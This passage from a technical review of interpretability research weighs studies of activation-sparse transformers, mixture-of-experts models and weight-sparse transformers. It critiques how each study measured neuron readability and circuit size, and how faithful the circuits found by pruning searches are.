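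Simple text also removes much of the pressure towards polysemanticity. Sharing a neuron between contexts lowers the loss when there are more contexts to distinguish than neurons, but the Sparse Transformer has 40,960 neurons for stories that repeat many of the same phrases. On web text, which includes citations, computer code and dozens of languages, each neuron would have to cover far more contexts under the same limit.

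### Small circuits in the Sparse Transformer

For individual predictions, Korznikov and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that could reproduce the whole model's prediction. They used 16 story openings, such as "She baked a cake and put it in the", for which the model gave its predicted word a probability of at least 80%. They counted a circuit as faithful if it alone gave that word at least 95% of the full model's probability.

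They found a faithful circuit of at most 50 neurons for 15 of the 16 prompts, with a median size of 12 neurons and a range of 3 to 49. But in five of those 15 cases, including the "mirror" prompt described earlier, removing the circuit still left the word with at least a third of its original probability.

The sparse circuits are small partly because of the top-k rule. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, at most 40 neurons are active on a token, so a circuit for a ten-token prompt can include at most 400 activations. The dense models would have many more, but Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits for them, so we can't tell from these results how much smaller the sparse circuits are. The 200-neuron grammar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B can't serve as the dense baseline because it comes from a different model and a different task.

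The random control is also weak. Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of the word "eat" at 99.8% of its original value. But if 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons are picked at random, on average only about 0.1 of them fire anywhere in a ten-token prompt. A stronger control would remove 11 random neurons from among those that fire.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the Sparse Transformer to watch polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer to reproduce the outputs of one of the Sparse Transformer's MLP layers. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, and no limit on how many could be active. After 50,000 training steps, its normalized squared error was 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy.

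To trace where each sparse neuron had gone, they averaged the activation of every dense neuron over the tokens on which that sparse neuron fired, then turned the averages into shares of their total:

$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{1024} m_{il}}$$

Here m_ij is the average activation of dense neuron j when sparse neuron i fires, and the shares for each sparse neuron add up to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's total, while about 150 sparse neurons were needed to account for 80% of a dense neuron's total.

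One example of this mixing is a dense neuron whose four largest sources are a neuron that fires on "own" and predicts body parts, one that fires on "they" and predicts verbs, one that fires on "together" and predicts "again" or "in", and one that fires on "upon" and predicts expressions of time. The dense neuron would have no obvious theme to someone who saw only the dense layer.

This supports the superposition hypothesis in a more realistic setting than toy models, because the features are neurons that a model learned from text rather than features researchers chose. Each feature ended up on a small group of the 1,024 dense neurons, and different features' groups overlapped. The weights are also consistent with this account. When Korznikov and colleagues predicted a dense neuron's input and output directions by averaging those of its sparse sources, the cosine similarity with the real directions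 was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

The figure of 150 adds little to the figure of 20, because if each of 8,192 sparse neurons occupies 20 of 1,024 dense ones, each dense neuron must be shared by an average of 20 × 8 = 160 sparse ones. The measure also exaggerates mixing, because up to eight sparse neurons fire on the same token and it attributes the dense layer's activity on that token to all of them. Even a dense neuron that copied a single sparse neuron would appear to have several sources.

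The finding about which features share neurons has a similar problem. Sparse neurons that often fired together had more similar distributions over the dense layer than those that tended not to. The average distance was about 0.29 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the dense layer uses the same neurons for features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues' toy models showed the opposite pattern, in which such features tended to have perpendicular directions. But if two sparse neurons fire on many of the same tokens, their averages come partly from the same data and will be similar whatever the dense layer has learned.

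Imitation also differs from ordinary training in ways that make polysemantic neurons more likely. The student had to reproduce everything its teacher did with an eighth of the neurons, whereas a dense layer in a language model can leave out features that do little for prediction, and the layers around it can adapt. The student also minimized squared error, while language models minimize cross-entropy, and the choice of loss can affect whether sharing a neuron helps reduce it. The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer produces superposition, but not whether the neurons of ordinary models are polysemantic for the same reason. A useful test would be to train a student with 8,192 neurons and no limit, which would have room to copy every sparse neuron separately.

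Korznikov and colleagues did train models of that width to imitate the sparse layer, but they limited the number of active units. A transcoder with 8,192 units, eight of them active at a time, reproduced the layer almost perfectly, with a normalized error of 0.009. Yet its units only partly matched the layer's neurons, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.71 for output directions and 0.56 for input directions. An SAE of the same size did worse, at 0.46 for output directions, even though the layer's output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary, which is exactly the structure SAEs are designed for.

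Korznikov and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs. If a near-perfect copy can use noticeably different units, the Sparse Transformer's own neurons could be only one of several sparse ways to describe the same computation.

### More specialized neurons with less sparsity

So far, limits on active neurons have gone together with readable neurons. Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Self-Ablating Transformers*. They also trained small models on TinyStories, with a winner-take-all rule that let only the k strongest units through. Learned gates determined which units passed, and the rule applied to attention units as well as neurons.

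Compared with ordinary training, the rule produced more localized circuits, more concentrated features and more specialized neurons, and the models predicted text about as well. But overall sparsity was lower. That would have been very unlikely if the rule had stayed in place, because it would have capped activity. Ferrao and colleagues used it only during training, and the finished model runs as a standard transformer, so its sparsity reflects how active the neurons are without a cap.

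Neurons can become more specialized and more active at once. Suppose French text and computer code each make up 2% of tokens. Before training with the rule, two neurons each fire on a quarter of the French and a quarter of the code, so each is active on 1% of tokens. After training, one fires on all the French and the other on all the code. Each now responds to only one kind of text but is active on 2% of tokens, twice as many as before.

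The result weakens the assumption that a lower active fraction itself makes neurons readable. Competition during training might matter more, by pushing each feature onto its own neuron. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also suggest this, since changing the starting biases or the learning rate was enough to produce mostly monosemantic neurons. Existing results from the Sparse Transformer can't separate these explanations because its rule applies both during and after training. One could separate them by removing the rule from a finished Sparse Transformer, retraining briefly if necessary, and scoring its neurons again.

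### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP layer into smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers usually do this to save computation, but it also enforces a kind of activation sparsity, because every neuron in an unchosen expert is off. With M experts of D neurons each, the layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j \sum_{i=1}^{D} \sigma(k_{ji} \cdot x)\, v_{ji}$$

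where ω_j is the router's weight for expert j, and is zero for most experts. This is one wide MLP layer whose neurons switch off in blocks.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a version called MoE-X to make individual neurons readable. It has eight experts and uses two per token. The experts use ReLU, so that many neurons inside a chosen expert are also zero, and the router favours experts that will have few active neurons. Calculating every activation to find these would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from the weights. If the inputs to an expert's neurons are roughly normally distributed with mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j, then

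$$\text{active neurons in expert } j \;\approx\; D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{s_j}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both μ_j and s_j are cheap to compute from x and the averages and variances of the expert's weights.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on written records of chess games, where the board position provides an objective list of 768 features, one for each kind of piece on each square. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each feature, averaged over all features. Reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a feature.

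| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X has the best scores, but the models in the table are matched only on the number of parameters they use per token. The dense models have 4,096 neurons per layer, while MoE-X has 16,384 and uses 4,096 at a time. Coverage counts only the best neuron for each feature, so having four times as many neurons gives MoE-X an advantage apart from any effect of sparsity.

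Other results in the same paper suggest that this advantage is large. Widening a dense model to 8,192 neurons gave it a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X achieved with twice as many neurons. The scores come from separate experiments and may not be strictly comparable, but they make it hard to attribute the coverage gain to sparsity. Yang and colleagues also found that a top-k rule usually raised coverage in dense chess models, though the strictest limits did not always give the highest coverage.

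Replacing GELU with ReLU inside the experts had a clearer effect on reconstruction, which rose from 0.734 to 0.829 with the standard router, while coverage hardly changed. Yang and colleagues report that ReLU reduces the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 in the full design, but the larger figure counts nonzero outputs, and GELU outputs are almost never exactly zero. In a more informative comparison between two ReLU versions, the special router cut the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166, and both scores rose by about 0.01.

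MoE-X's results also depend on how it was trained. It started from the weights of a trained dense model and was then trained further. A dense model given the same extra training scored 0.377 on coverage and 0.674 on reconstruction, still clearly below MoE-X. When Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored only 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below that dense model. They attribute the lower score to each expert seeing only a fraction of the training data.

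They then trained MoE-X on web text and tested descriptions of 1,000 random neurons, using equal numbers of examples from each tenth of a neuron's range of activations. This sampling avoids both the preference for strong activations and the advantage of having more neurons to pick from. The smaller version of MoE-X roughly matched SAE features from GPT-2, and a larger one surpassed them. However, the smaller version used 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2, and it also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 19.4 compared with 22.8 on one collection of web pages.

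### Experts as the unit to interpret

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to make whole experts monosemantic by having a great many of them. Each layer has 262,144 experts, but it doesn't store them separately. In one version, it stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves and builds an expert from any pair:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

U_i holds the input directions, V_j holds the output directions, and b_i and c_j are constants. Each pairing of an input half with an output half gives a different expert, so 512 of each give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each input half has 16 neurons, so the layer has only 8,192 neurons. Experts with the same input half use the same neurons but differ in their outputs and in how strongly the router selects them. In an example that accompanies the code, Park and colleagues show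 11 experts active on the word "of" and 102 on "County".

Park and colleagues compared Monet with a dense Llama-style model that had about the same total number of parameters and the same training data. On eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt, the dense model averaged 48.4% and the better version of Monet averaged 47.8%. To test interpretability, they labelled experts by the subject that activated them and deleted those for one subject. In a version for computer code, deleting the Python experts lowered the success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on problems in five other languages.

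Deleting neurons from the dense model damaged non-target subjects more than deleting experts from Monet did. The comparison was uneven because the labelling rule selected an average of 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject but only 2.2% of Monet's experts, and removing a larger share of a model should do more harm to other subjects. A group of experts can also be specific to Python without each expert having one meaning, just as a circuit can be specific to a task even when its neurons are polysemantic.

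In Yang and colleagues' chess tests, both versions of Monet scored below the dense GELU model, with coverage scores of 0.312 and 0.283. They suspect that the experts can't work independently because they share parts. However, the tests scored neurons rather than experts, so the low scores don't settle the claim that Monet's experts are monosemantic.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models might already have more readable neurons than dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) probed 12 dense and mixture-of-experts models for 58 concepts. The best single neuron detected a concept more accurately in the mixture-of-experts models, especially in those that used a smaller share of their experts per token. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. The two models are about the same size overall, so size alone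 doesn't explain the result.

The scoring also favoured experts because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. A neuron could therefore get a perfect score for detecting Python while missing most Python code, if that code went to other experts. The researchers then kept the best score from any expert in any layer. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an expert that receives 6% of them has about 300, of which 75 are for testing. The best of many scores from such small samples will tend to be too high.

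### What a fair comparison must match

It is hard to match one dense baseline to a sparse model on both loss and width, because limiting the number of active neurons usually makes a model of a given width predict less well. It is better to use two fully trained baselines, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Stopping a wide dense model's training when it reaches the sparse model's loss could make it less readable for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Yang and colleagues found that coverage in their chess models kept improving after the loss had levelled off. Scoring a random sample of neurons, instead of the best neuron for each feature, also keeps a wider model from scoring higher just because it has more neurons to choose from.

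The comparison also requires measuring the dense model's natural active fraction in a way that suits its activation function. Researchers could then train sparse models with limits at that level, somewhat below it and far below it. If readability improved even with a limit at the natural level, lower activity could not be the reason, and the fixed cap or its effect on training would be a better explanation. If readability improved only at a limit of something like 8 neurons in 8,192, ordinary training would be far from producing the same benefit. Applying each limit to the trained dense model as well would separate the effect of discarding weak activations from the effect of training under the limit.

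Finally, both models should be sampled the same way across the full range of activation strengths. One method orders a neuron's firings by strength and takes equal numbers of examples from each tenth, which represents weak activations as often as they occur. For the neuron with 10 strong and 90 weak firings, only a tenth of the test examples would be strong. Sampling equally from equal intervals of strength, as Bricken and colleagues did, gives strong activations more weight but still covers the weak ones. Scoring each level of strength separately could show whether a limit removes a neuron's unrelated weak meanings or only makes its strongest one clearer.

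## Enforcing sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Limiting the number of active neurons controls how often a neuron fires, but not which neurons it connects to. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream. When neuron i fires, it changes the input to a later neuron j in proportion to k_j · v_i, which is almost never exactly zero. Each first-layer neuron therefore connects directly to all 32,768 neurons in the four later layers. Many of these connections may be accidents of overlapping directions, but someone tracing the neuron's role can't tell in advance which ones to ignore. The dense circuits that Arora and colleagues found have the same problem, since they have few neurons but about 100,000 connections.

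Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, uses "circuit sparsity" in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* to mean that most features have no connection to most others, not that a circuit has few units. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee this, but weight sparsity does if we treat the model's own neurons and residual stream coordinates as the features.

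For example, suppose each neuron reads from 4 of 2,048 residual coordinates and writes to 4, all chosen at random. A neuron can directly affect a later one only if it writes to a coordinate that the later one reads. The chance of this is about 4 × 4 / 2,048, or 0.8%, compared with practically 100% in a dense model.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, most with eight layers and 2,048 residual coordinates. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and usually lowered the share they kept over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

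A zeroed weight still receives a gradient, unlike a ReLU neuron that never fires. The weight can become nonzero again if one update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept. The set of connections can therefore change during training, but once training ends it is the same for every input.

Gao and colleagues added one dense part to the model, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. They included it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorise which tokens commonly follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but its role is easy to understand.

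They also limited activations, keeping only the largest quarter at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. This limit is loose compared with the 2.7% of neurons that ordinary training left active in T5-Base, or the 0.1% that Korznikov and colleagues allowed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse. With sparse weights, more activations could be nonzero before features became polysemantic.

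The residual stream had no such limit, yet its activations became more concentrated as the weights became sparser. Because residual values are rarely exactly zero, Gao and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large. The change is plausibly because fewer components write to each coordinate, so it stays near zero more often. This is a kind of emergent activation sparsity in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that sparser weights would make MLP neurons fire less often if the limit were removed.

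### Finding a circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the residual coordinates that each layer reads or writes, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

Each node has a switch m_i, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. A node outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation over the training data, ā_i. The search adjusts the switches to minimize the task loss plus a charge c for every node kept:

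$$\tilde a_i = m_i a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i, \qquad \text{objective} = \ell_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i$$

The final circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, which means it typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's output before measuring the loss, and they aren't sure this step is justified in general.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

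However, counting edges favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit has ten input coordinates, ten neurons and ten output coordinates. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every coordinate, which makes 200 edges. In a sparse model where each neuron reads from one coordinate and writes to one, the circuit has only 20 edges, although it has the same 30 nodes.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar effect in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 image classes. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

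These results show that a circuit can lose most of its edges and still involve as many parts. They don't contradict the language model results, because Zhang removed weights after training, and a model that trains with few weights has more opportunity to reorganise its computation.

### A circuit for closing quotes

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and uses one attention head. The head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies an average of the earlier tokens' "values", weighted toward better matches.

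OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps:

1. The opening token puts single and double quotes on different residual coordinates.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these coordinates. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value. It therefore finds the opening quote and copies its type to the current token.
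4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

To see how step 3 works, suppose there are 20 earlier tokens and the match is 4 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for any other token. The weight on the opening quote is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 19), or about 0.74, so the head outputs about 0.74 for a double quote and −0.74 for a single one, even though 19 of the 20 tokens are irrelevant.

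The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, 9 of them within the circuit. A person could inspect all 41, which would be impossible for a neuron with thousands of connections. Still, Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of their three example circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. On the wider training data, only some of the nodes in the quote circuit had a single meaning.

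### Predicting the full model's mistakes

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect nested lists.

This mechanism should fail on long lists. One open bracket in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, while two in 40 give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unpruned model, and it closed long nested lists with a single bracket, as predicted. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment made it close a flat list with a double bracket. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

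These tests are stronger evidence than circuit size because they check a prediction about the whole model on unfamiliar inputs. But this circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the simplified description omits 59 other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace such a circuit without already knowing the task.

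### The cost of sparse weights

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues partly offset this tradeoff by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, they struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

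Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Zeros scattered through a matrix save little time on current chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which handle scattered weights better. Training also has to compute gradients for the zeroed weights, because any of them might become nonzero again. Many neurons also permanently stop activating during training, which wastes some of the model's capacity.

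Gao calls this a "terrible cost". In the post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, he doubts that anyone will train leading models this way. The goal is instead a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" to a fixed dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion, as well as good predictions when the computation starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

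They tested two bridged models by changing one hand-picked node in the sparse model and using the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In the first test, changing a node for quote type from "double" to "single" sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single closing quote. In the second, changing a node that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

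This suggests that the sparse nodes correspond to directions the dense model uses. It doesn't show that the dense model computes them the same way, because a bridge could match the two models' activations at one layer even if the models computed those activations differently.

### Do the circuits match the model's own computation?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment, in work done during a fellowship at Anthropic. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and compared them with a dense model. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size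 in nodes, so the advantage doesn't depend on counting edges.

The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that they didn't always reflect what the full model was doing.

Drori turned a pronoun task into a nonsense task, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes needed for the real pronoun task. Choosing which nodes to keep is a powerful form of training. For example, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some choices can produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

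In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when predicting the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, so the circuit leaves out an important part of the original mechanism. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels are almost inactive except on names.

Some nodes play a different role in a circuit than in the full model. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but its activation in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question. Drori found two similar cases in circuits for another pronoun task.

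**Different behaviour on new inputs.** That task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. Of Drori's 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit with a low enough loss. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of these circuits gave it almost none, which shows that they used the wrong rule.

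Normalisation helps explain how small circuits can succeed. Suppose ten nodes each contribute slightly to the right answer and the search keeps two. If everything else shrinks in proportion, the final normalisation step multiplies what remains by about five and restores the original contribution. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger. These circuits generalised better in one model and worse in another, so this was only a partial solution. Zhang found that similar rescaling in vision transformers could make circuits in pruned models look smaller relative to those in dense models.

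Not all of Drori's results carry over directly to the original circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from the original team, wrote that they had generally found smaller circuits with averages in their own experiments. The commenter also praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns changed their behaviour.

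Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Part of this test replaces each irrelevant node's activation with its value on other text, which preserves its natural variation. In early experiments, this part was much harder to pass than a test that replaces the activation with its average.

Another commenter proposed letting an adversary restore any of the removed nodes. Suppose one node adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3, so they cancel in the full model. A search can create a false circuit by keeping the first and removing the second, but an adversary would expose it by putting the second back.

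Drori describes the results as a problem with the search for circuits, not with training sparse models. The successful predictions about brackets suggest that at least some circuits capture the full model's behaviour. But the 16-fold advantage depends on the same kind of search, so it could be larger or smaller with a method that finds only faithful circuits.

### Interpreting individual weights

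One way to avoid this search is to study each weight over all of the model's text, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for two sparse and two dense models. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those tokens. A rule might be "the current token is import or from".

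They then tested whether the weight matters where the rule applies and nowhere else. Let CE₀ be the full model's loss and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight works only where rule f holds, and CE_¬f the loss when it works only where f doesn't hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

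$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.008, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover the full loss increase without explaining when the weight matters.

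The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight had to score well on average over ten new text samples, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
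| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 listing for this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test roughly halved the sparse models' results and removed most of the dense models' results. The two story models provide the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text, and the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's.

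The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing it moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. Also, rules based on nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights with a clear role may have failed.

Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of the model's parameters are interpretable if we include the zeros. A zero weight is interpretable in the sense that it does nothing, but counting the zeros doesn't help us understand the remaining connections.

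Individual weights can also reveal more than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. For a weight in the quote circuit, rules based only on the current token failed (the best scored −0.98), but a rule that could also refer to the preceding eight tokens scored 0.83. These rules describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it computes.

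### What sparse connections can rule out

Researchers can observe emergent activation sparsity only on the texts they run, so a neuron that was inactive on all of them could still fire on the next one. A zero weight, however, is zero for every input, and no normalisation step can restore it. If a neuron has nine nonzero input weights, only the nine corresponding input coordinates can directly affect it.

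Indirect effects are much harder to exclude. In the earlier example, where each neuron reads from 4 coordinates and writes to 4, a neuron in a layer of 8,192 connects directly to about 64 neurons in each later layer. It has about 64 × 64 = 4,096 routes through one intermediate layer and about 262,000 through two, which is an average of 32 routes to each neuron in the destination layer. Almost any neuron could therefore influence almost any other a few layers later, even without attention. These counts assume random connections, which real models don't have, but sparse weights alone don't force a model to keep its computations separate.

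As in a top-k model, the strength of an activation can carry information. In the bracket circuit, one node has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node's activation with one of two values. This often worked, but generally less well in models with fewer nonzero weights. The results were noisy, but they suggest that restricting connections may push more information into activation strengths, where an on-or-off description would miss it.

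Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several nodes that were shared with other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Sparse weights therefore rule out hidden direct connections but only make other hidden computation easier to look for. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.
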